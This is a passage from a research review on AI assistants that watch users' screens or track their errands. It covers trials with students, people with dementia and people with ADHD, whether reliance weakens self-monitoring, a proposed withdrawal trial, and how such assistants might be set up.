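The size of this bias can be roughly estimated from IntentionBench, the researchers' test set. Without the opening questions, the model flagged 63% of off-task screenshots and, by the same arithmetic as before, about 5.7% of on-task ones. With the questions, it flagged 75% and 3.2%. If people were off-task for exactly 10% of the time in both weeks, the model would have flagged about 11.4% of screenshots in the reminder week and 10.4% in the assistant week, a difference of one point. Choi and colleagues found a difference of six points. Real intentions are often vaguer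 than those in the test, so the bias may be larger, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

A second problem, which is harder to measure, is that after a few days people learn what triggers the alerts and may avoid those screens without working any harder. Software that monitors only the computer would record someone as focused even if they had picked up their phone instead of opening YouTube.

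The ratings don't depend on the model, but people may have rated their sessions more highly because the assistant had praised them all week. The correlation between their ratings and the model's estimates of off-task time was only −0.20, so sessions that people thought had gone well often had about as much estimated off-task time as other sessions. Either the model or the users must often have been wrong, and the trial can't show which.

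Typing an intention seems to have helped by itself. The simple reminder raised focus by 0.44 points over the logging program, about half the assistant's 0.84-point gain. In the interviews, 17 of the 22 participants said entering an intention into the simple reminder had helped them act on it. Someone who doesn't want software reading their screen could therefore get a good part of the benefit by writing down what they are about to do.

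### Whether people still notice for themselves

One participant compared Intent Assistant to a car's lane-keeping feature. With lane keeping, the car stays in its lane whether the driver watches the road or leaves it to the car. Similarly, a low off-task ratio doesn't show whether people catch themselves drifting or wait for the alert.

The assistant may have made people more aware of their habits. In a written survey after each week, half of the participants reported no clear insight into their computer use from the logging program, and 41% reported none from the simple reminder. With Intent Assistant, everyone reported learning something, such as how often they checked social media, but they may have been repeating information from the alerts.

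Ten participants also described benefits away from the computer after a week with the assistant, compared with eight after a week with the simple reminder and two after a week with the logging program. One went to bed earlier because they wasted less time online at night, a benefit that comes from finishing sooner rather than from better self-monitoring. Another said they now got sidetracked less in daily life, which would be closer to a lasting skill. The interviews took place the day after each week ended, too soon to tell whether the change lasted.

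But Choi and colleagues warn that people could rely on the program too much to regulate themselves, since some participants thought of it as a mate, a manager or a parent. The researchers did not test for this, and acknowledge that one week is too short to show long-term effects.

The trial contains a crude withdrawal test, because many participants lost the assistant partway through and switched to another program. The random order makes it unlikely that one program happened to get the easier weeks. But the researchers' statistical model does not account for order, and they report no test of whether one week affected the next. The trial would understate the assistant's benefit if people learned from it to stay on task and so did better the following week, or overstate it if they drifted more once the alerts stopped.

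About half of the participants probably used the assistant before the simple reminder. The researchers could compare this group's off-task time in the reminder week with that of the people who had not yet used the assistant. But with 11 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.25 standard deviations.

### A field study that took the help away

Fang, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Habit Formation in Pre-Meal Photo Capture*, deliberately withdrew support from 54 participants who wanted to get into the habit of photographing their main meals before eating. Participants had support for two weeks, lost it for one, and got it back for two more if they chose to continue. For a third of them, the support was a phone notification five minutes before each mealtime. The others could look back at their earlier photos, or send photos to a researcher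 or chatbot for encouragement.

Participants photographed 64% of their meals in time during the first two weeks, 66% during the week without support and 65% when support returned. They also said they increasingly remembered without prompting, with most of that improvement in the first two weeks. This is encouraging, but every group had some kind of support, so the study can't show whether people would have learned the habit just as well without it.

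People also did not rely on memory alone in the week without the researchers' support, when 32 of the 54 said they deliberately reminded themselves. One person set alarms but could still turn one off and forget the photo.

A meal is also a good cue, because it comes several times a day and the food is in front of the person when it is time to act. Someone who has been watching videos for twenty minutes instead of writing a report has no comparable cue. Fang and colleagues' result therefore applies better to taking a tablet with breakfast than to noticing a lapse of attention.

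Evidence from another kind of help is less reassuring. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people did arithmetic or reading comprehension with an AI system for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Solving a sum is very different from noticing a missed goal, but the studies of watching assistants lack this comparison with people who never had the help.

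### Older adults and people with dementia

People with memory problems have the most to gain from an assistant that notices what they have missed. In *Investigating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence Powered Interfaces*, Maddali, Dixon and colleagues (2022) analysed interviews with 17 people with mild to moderate dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that leaves most daily activities intact. One participant imagined a device asking whether he had closed the fridge or turned off the stove. Others wanted a device to check with them before stepping in.

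Most field studies for these groups test reminders that go off at set times, and the largest found little benefit. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”*, followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden for 18 months. Half received a tablet app with reminders for medicine and appointments. Nurses counted pills and found no significant difference in how reliably the two groups took their medicine. Quality of life was slightly better with the app, by 0.75 points on a scale from 13 to 52, but the app also included games and photographs, so the reminders may not have caused the difference. About 40% of participants dropped out, twice as many as the researchers had planned for. This left about 650 people, fewer than the 788 they had calculated they needed.

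Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, tried something closer to an assistant that holds a person's goals. Fifteen older adults with dementia or mild cognitive impairment each chose two or three goals with a psychologist, and an Alexa device prompted them about these for 12 weeks. Nine met their goals, but the 15 people in the comparison group had not set any, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded without the device. The group with the device reported using more memory strategies afterwards. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and people may have counted the device itself as a strategy.

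In other home studies, researchers have mostly looked at whether people use the device. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) looks back at three 10-week deployments of a commercial voice assistant with 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and their caregiver. The researchers measured the number and quality of conversations with the device. Many conversations could mean that the device helps people remember, or that they can no longer manage without it.

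Lai and Mihailidis (2026) show in *Remindful* how hard such records are to interpret. They put reminder tablets in the homes of two people with dementia. In one home, somebody acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders over four weeks, but other family members also noticed and acted on them. In the other, 252 of 979 were acknowledged over eight weeks, but the man sometimes did a task after its reminder had expired, so the log recorded a miss even though he had done it.

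The reminders in that second home sometimes asked about things the man believed he had already done. According to his wife, he would say, "I have no idea what I really do." A mistaken alert about YouTube briefly irritates a student, but a machine that contradicts someone who already doubts their memory may do more damage, whether or not the machine is right. An assistant for people with dementia should therefore ask whether they have taken the tablet instead of saying they haven't, unless it has good evidence.

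### People with ADHD

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often have trouble starting tasks, staying with them and returning to them after an interruption, so a watching assistant seems well suited to them. Researchers have hardly tested one. *Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies* (2026) covers 17 papers on tools for adults with ADHD, and only four describe software or devices that sense a person's state and nudge them.

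Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD*, built an assistant that tracks which windows are active and when the user goes idle. They struggled to recruit software engineers with ADHD, and only one tried it. The other evaluators were experts who watched a recorded demonstration. Deshmukh (2025), in *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity*, designed a similar assistant after surveying about 25 people with ADHD, who wanted quiet check-ins and support that adapted to their own rhythms. The survey is useful for design, but it doesn't show whether the assistant works or how people would cope if they lost it.

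### A trial that could answer the question

The following design would test whether people notice their own distractions at a computer better or worse after using a watching assistant.

| Phase | Assistant group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 week | Software records lapses but stays silent | Same |
| Use, 3 weeks | Software sends alerts, but withholds one in ten at random | Software stays silent |
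| Withdrawal, 2 weeks | Software stays silent, and users know that it will | Same |

Everyone would type an intention and answer the same opening questions in all three phases, so the groups would differ only in the alerts and the model would have the same information about both. People should also label a sample of screenshots from every phase, without knowing which group each came from, so that the result doesn't depend only on the model's labels.

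The main measure would be the share of lapses after which a person returns to their task within two minutes without an alert. Someone may return because a video has ended rather than because they noticed the lapse, but this can happen in the comparison group too.

The withheld alerts would show how people behave while they still trust the assistant. Intent Assistant already misses about a quarter of lapses, so its users would hardly notice a few more missed alerts, and each person could have many catch trials rather than one. If the assistant group returned to their task more slowly than the comparison group when alerts were withheld, that would mean they had come to depend on the alerts. If they were still slower in the withdrawal phase, knowing they would get no alerts would not have been enough to restore the skill.

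At the end of each day, participants would also estimate how long they had been off-task, and once a week they would predict how they would do without alerts. The researchers could then see whether people's knowledge of their own lapses changes along with the lapses themselves.

Forgotten errands need a separate test, because they happen too rarely for researchers to withhold one alert in ten. Participants could agree to send the researchers a message at times they choose themselves, as the students in Cauvin and colleagues' study did, while the assistant checks whether they have sent it. The assistant would then withhold one alert from each person without warning. The tasks should be harmless to forget, since nobody should withhold a medicine reminder from someone who relies on it.

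Two earlier studies offer practical models. In Sanders and Boot's *Usability of the Smartwatch as a Reminder Aid for Older Adults* (2023), half of the 27 participants used their usual methods to remember a daily survey for ten days before they received a smartwatch. This gives a baseline for how people cope, including with notes and calendars. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) shows that withdrawal is feasible on a large scale. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants for people who normally used ChatGPT every day, and the researchers checked compliance among 625 participants. The study measured well-being and social behaviour, not memory. In the trial proposed here, it would be better to record any alarms or other assistants people turn to than to ban them, because finding a substitute is part of how people cope.

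### How many people it would need

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The best available guide is the loss Fellers found after people gave up a reminder, which was 0.36 standard deviations. If each person serves as their own comparison, *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people is approximately

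*n* = (2.8 ÷ *d*)² + 1.9

With *d* = 0.36, the formula gives about 63 people. By the same formula, a study of 22 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 or larger. If Choi and colleagues had added a final week without any aid and found no loss, they could easily have missed one of the size Fellers found.

They did detect a difference in off-task time of only 0.28, which seems to contradict this, but they measured it against the variation between hundreds of separate sessions, not between people. Their model also allows some people to be more distractible than others but assumes that the assistant helps everyone equally. If it helps some people much more than others, the result is less certain to hold beyond these 22 people than the tiny p-value suggests.

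The proposed trial compares two groups of different people, which takes more participants than testing the same people under both conditions. Detecting an effect of 0.36 would need about 123 people in each group. The baseline week reduces that number, because the researchers can adjust for how well each person noticed lapses to begin with. If baseline and final scores correlated at 0.6, which is a guess, about 80 people in each group would be enough. To allow for a fifth dropping out, the researchers should recruit about 200 people in total.

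Sixty-three people would be enough if each had several recurring goals and the assistant watched a random half of those goals. But alerts about some goals might also change how people handle the others, as a reminder for one rule seems to have done in Fellers's experiments. The comparison between the two halves would then no longer be fair.

Fellers's students used their reminder for only about ten minutes, so the effect of several weeks with an assistant could be much larger or smaller. If the effect were 0.2, the trial would need 394 people in each group before allowing for the baseline, the same number Ghani and colleagues calculated for their trial.

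## Setting up an assistant so that the user still notices a missed goal

Nobody has run a trial like the one proposed above, so anyone setting up an assistant now has to choose its settings based on laboratory tasks, a few field studies and inference. The choices that matter most for self-monitoring are which errands the user also tries to remember, what the assistant shows about its state and its list, whether it sometimes stays silent on purpose, and how it words an alert.

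### Errands worth keeping in mind as well

A user can leave an errand entirely to the assistant or also keep it in mind as a backup. Dupre and Ball think the backup is worth the effort only when the reminder might fail, for example on a phone with a low battery. This fits the break-even calculation, in which keeping the school run in mind was worthwhile.

People may well do the opposite, since they prefer to hand over their most valuable intentions, as Gilbert and colleagues point out. An assistant could counter this by asking a question such as "Where will you be at a quarter past three?" whenever it records an errand that would have serious consequences if missed. To answer, the user has to picture the moment when they need to act, and people who pictured specific cues did better in one of Scullin and colleagues' experiments. This might protect users if the alert failed, but that is a guess.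 The assistant should ask such questions rarely, since some of Choi and colleagues' participants grew tired of a few questions per session.

Simply telling users to stay alert probably achieves little, since doubting the reminder did not reliably help Dupre and Ball's participants when it failed.

### Helping people judge their own memory

To decide which errands need a reminder or a backup, people have to know which ones they would forget. The most direct way to help is to tell them, and this removed the bias towards reminders when Gilbert, Bird and colleagues tried it. Good advice depends on knowing how well the person remembers without help, and an assistant rarely knows this. It could count how often the user acts before the alert goes off, but that would underestimate the memory of anyone who waits for the alert.

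Researchers have tried training people to make the estimate themselves. Engeler and Gilbert had people predict their score before each of nine practice trials, then showed them the prediction, the real score and whether they had guessed too high or too low. Their average confidence ended up within a point of their true accuracy, but they still chose reminders too often. Ngai and Gilbert gave similar training in five trials and added a £1 bonus for people who scored in the top half.

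A third approach changes how the choice between reminders and memory is described. Most people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000, but would rather risk an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, reasoned that a reminder is like the certain option and memory is like the gamble. If so, people should be more willing to rely on memory when using reminders is presented as a loss.

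In the first experiment, some of the 141 participants gained points for each special circle. The others lost 10 points for a circle they missed, 1 to 9 points for one they got right with a reminder, and nothing for one they got right from memory. In the second experiment, 300 people did both versions for money, with payoffs that differed only in wording. The table shows the average reminder bias in these experiments and in the training studies.

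| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Bias without the change | Bias with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engeler and Gilbert | Predictions and feedback, fixed pay | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Ngai and Gilbert, experiment 1 | Predictions and feedback, bonus | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| Ngai and Gilbert, experiment 2 | Predictions and feedback, bonus | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Fröscher and colleagues, experiment 1 | Loss wording | 2.00 | 0.81 |
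| Fröscher and colleagues, experiment 2 | Loss wording, pay by results | 1.28 | 0.58 |

Loss wording more than halved the bias both times but never removed it. The wording helps only people who use too many reminders. It would move people who already use too few further from the best choice, and young adults seem to be overconfident about acting on time in daily life. Fröscher and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the wording to each person's bias.

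Wording the reminder itself in terms of losses may have no effect. In *Getting to the Top of the Mind*, Mullainathan and Zinman report field experiments in which three banks sent customers messages about their savings commitments. Messages that mentioned both the savings goal and the financial incentive worked particularly well, but whether the wording emphasized gains or losses made no significant difference. This setting differs from that of Fröscher and colleagues, whose participants were deciding whether to use a reminder.

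### Why the results vary

The training results vary partly because of who happened to be in the comparison group. In Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment, untrained people were about as biased (0.79) as trained people had been in the first (0.81). A shift this large between samples can easily hide the effect of five practice trials.

Averages also hide the intended effect of training, which is to make some people more confident and others less. Ngai and Gilbert therefore measured how far each person was from their own best choice, in either direction. In the second experiment, this error was 2.42 points without training, 2.29 for people who only made predictions, 1.86 for those who also saw their real score, and 1.99 for those who were also told whether they had guessed too high or too low. Seeing a prediction next to the result therefore seems to be what helps. The gain is modest, and the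 researchers had not registered this measure in advance, though the error also fell in their first experiment (from 2.30 to 1.91).

Money may matter too. Engeler and Gilbert paid everyone the same, so participants who learned that their memory was better than they had thought still had little reason to make the effort to use it.

False feedback seems to fail for a different reason. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) told some of their 159 students that they had scored around the 20th percentile on memory tests and others that they had scored around the 80th, regardless of their real scores. In the copying task mentioned earlier, students given the low score opened the window showing each pattern 5.4 times on average, and those given the high score opened it 5.1 times. That difference could easily be due to chance.

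Ngai and Gilbert suggest that people may not believe false feedback, but these students evidently did, since it changed their predictions for the copying task. Grinschgl and colleagues' own explanation is more convincing. They propose that people base their choice of method on their experience of the task in front of them more than on general beliefs about their memory. In the studies where confidence did predict reminder use, people had usually practised the task first.

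Students told that their memory was poor behaved almost identically to those told it was good, but 77% of the first group said they had mainly looked back instead of memorising, compared with 45% of the second. An evaluator who wants to know how much users depend on an assistant should therefore measure what they do instead of relying on what they say.

These findings suggest that an assistant should record the user's prediction when they hand over an errand and show it again beside the outcome. Ngai and Gilbert recommend something similar, because their participants misremembered their earlier confidence as closer to their real score than it had been. Feedback on a group of similar errands ("you expected to make eight calls unprompted and made five") may be more useful than feedback on one, because the students in Cauvin and colleagues' study were bad at predicting individual messages. Nobody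 has tested whether such training still works when days pass between prediction and result, or whether it carries over from one kind of errand to another.

### Showing that the assistant is working

An assistant can run silently, or it can show the user that it is working and warn them when it is not. Peper and Ball's experiments support giving a warning, but the rest of this choice is based on inference.

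A service that is down can't report its own failure, so the warning has to come from something still running. A phone could keep a copy of the day's alerts, check regularly that it can reach the service and notify the user if it can't. The notice should name the errands at risk. If it reads only "Reminders are unavailable", the user has to recall what the reminders were for. Peper and colleagues found that prompts naming only part of an unfamiliar intention helped much less than prompts naming all of it.

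A permanent green "connected" light is a weaker safeguard, because people may stop seeing it and it doesn't show whether the assistant picked up a particular errand. A short confirmation when the user sets the errand ("Ring pharmacy, 5.30 today") does show this, and it lets the user correct a wrong hour. If a phone gives a warning every time it loses signal in a lift, its owner will learn to ignore the warnings, so it should warn only when the connection might not return before something is due.

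### A list the user can check

Checking a list against other sources can catch errors. Maddali and colleagues analysed interviews with people with dementia, one of whom described getting the time of an appointment wrong. She discovered the mistake by hearing the time from Alexa and seeing it in her calendar.

Checking the assistant's list helps users catch wrong times and plans they have since dropped, but it is a poor way to catch an errand the assistant never captured, because they would have to remember the errand to notice it was missing. The assistant could ask users each morning what they mean to do that day before showing them the list. Any errand they mention that isn't on the list is one the assistant failed to capture, and any listed errand they don't mention is one they might forget without an alert. Users would also get a little practice at recalling their intentions, though only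 when prompted, rather than on their own when they need to act.

No study has tried this routine, but it fits the advice in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026). The paper discusses how hard it is for teachers and AI tutors to judge when to withdraw help, and recommends focusing less on the timing and more on helping students reflect and regulate themselves while they use the AI.

### Leaving some errands unprompted

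If people lose practice at remembering the intentions they hand over, an assistant could withhold some prompts on purpose to keep them in practice. Users would then miss some goals that constant prompting would have helped them meet.

Fellers's first two-phase experiment allows a rough estimate of how the two compare. Suppose the assistant is unavailable, with the user's knowledge, on a share *q* of occasions, and deliberately stays silent on a share *g* of the others. The silences reduce the total number of misses only if

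*q* × (unaided performance gained through practice) > (1 − *q*) × *g* × (performance with prompts − performance without)

Practice improved the performance of Fellers's students by about 15 percentage points, and a prompt improved it by 93 − 39 = 54 points. If the assistant deliberately stays silent one time in ten, and if that prevents the whole loss from lack of practice, which is a generous assumption, the gaps help overall only when the assistant is out of action more than about 26% of the time (*q* > 0.26). Few assistants fail that often, so deliberate gaps are a poor way to protect against outages. They make sense for someone who expects to manage without the assistant for a long period, values the ability for its own sake, or loses little by missing the occasions used for practice. Practising only on unimportant errands may not protect the important ones, because Fellers found the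 loss mostly in the rule that had had the reminder.

Gaps in reminders can also do harm. *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword* describes a trial of a vocabulary app in which students received reminders on some days and not on others. They studied more often on reminder days than on other days, but no more often than a control group that had no reminders. On days without a reminder, they studied less often than the control group, and less and less as time went on. They may have come to treat a day without a reminder as a day off. An assistant that withholds prompts should therefore tell the user which errands it is leaving to them.

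Support can also fade according to what the user does. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) presents a programming tutor that adjusts how much help it gives to the learner's behaviour, whereas earlier AI tutors fixed the level in advance. Simply giving less help may not be enough. In earlier work the paper reviews, a tutor that refused to write code and an unrestricted assistant both raised scores on the task, but neither improved what students learned. For errands, an assistant could similarly delay its alert a little after the user has acted unprompted several times, and move it earlier again after a miss.

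Delaying the alert avoids much of the trade-off when there is time to spare before the deadline. Someone who means to ring the pharmacy after a three o'clock meeting can try to remember it then, and the assistant can alert them at half past five only if the call log shows no call. The user may still come to wait for the later alert, and the delay doesn't work for an errand due at an exact time.

### Naming the lapse or asking the user to check

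At half past five the assistant could tell the user that they haven't rung the pharmacy, or it could ask, "Is there anything you meant to do before six?" The open question leaves the user to notice the omission, but it may fail in the case that matters most, when the user has completely forgotten the errand. The most effective messages in Mullainathan and Zinman's experiments were also specific.

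Even when an open question works, it may not build the habit of reflecting. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues, but does not show, that professionals who reflect only when the software asks are not necessarily learning to reflect without it, and may lack the habit if the software goes away. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) sets out a way to test this idea for writing. It gives people prompts that help them specify goals and break up tasks, then looks at whether any benefit remains when they work with AI without the prompts. The same test would suit an assistant that watches for missed goals.

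A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to ask first without naming the errand, then name it a few minutes later if the user hasn't acted. This works only if the errand can wait that long. When the assistant names the errand, it should ask whether the user has done it rather than say they haven't, as advised earlier for people with dementia, because the user may, for example, have already made the call from another phone.

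The tone may also matter over months. In a study by Grinschgl and colleagues, students who were falsely told that their memory was below average rated their general memory lower at the end of the session. An assistant that mentions only lapses gives true but one-sided feedback, and its user might reasonably come to think their memory is worse than it is and hand over still more tasks. Occasionally mentioning the errands they did without help would give a fairer picture.

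### A daily tablet and a failing memory

Suppose a woman with early dementia takes a tablet every morning, and she would remember it half the time unaided and 95% of the time with a prompt (these figures are invented). If her assistant stayed silent one day in ten to keep her in practice, she would miss about 16 more tablets a year. Her unaided memory is also likely to get worse even with practice, so the assistant should prompt her every day.

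The plan also shouldn't depend on her noticing a missed dose. A pill box with a compartment for each day shows whether she has taken Tuesday's tablet, even if she doesn't remember and the internet is down. Without that check, a mistaken prompt about a missed dose could lead her to take two. Whether a missed dose or a double one is more dangerous depends on the medicine, so a pharmacist or doctor should help decide what the assistant does when it is unsure whether she has taken her tablet.

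If the assistant stops working, the warning should also go to someone who can check on the user. One man in Maddali and colleagues' study skipped lunch unless a device prompted him with a message his wife had recorded. Participants disagreed about how visible the help should be. One wanted prompts so seamless that he would hardly notice them, while another wanted notice of any change so he could prepare. A third suggested a picture of someone taking their pills. The participants used technology regularly and were 62 on average, and people with more advanced dementia may need something else.

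Even daily prompts may not be enough, as Ghani and colleagues' trial suggests, so someone should still count what is left in the box.

### A student's study goals

A student who wants to learn vocabulary every day loses little by missing one session and will probably want to keep studying after deleting the app. Daily reminders look like a poor choice for this student, because students who got them in the vocabulary trial did not study more than the control group, even on reminder days.

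Tying the study session to something that already happens each day, such as the bus ride home, would probably work better. *HabitWalk*, a paper on a walking trial, cites a pooled analysis of ten trials in which programmes to build exercise habits strengthened them by about 0.31 standard deviations. That effect is fairly small, varied a lot between trials, and may not apply to studying.

The assistant could record the student's study sessions without prompting them. On Sunday the student predicts how many sessions they will manage, and a week later they see the prediction beside the number they completed. If that number falls for two weeks running, the assistant resumes prompting for a while. If the student also uses software that watches the screen, it could wait several minutes before asking whether they are doing what they intended. The wait is worth a few minutes of lost study because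 it shows whether they can notice a lapse themselves.

The same student should still have an ordinary alarm for the exam registration deadline. The deadline comes only once, so there is no skill to keep up, and missing it could set the student back a year.
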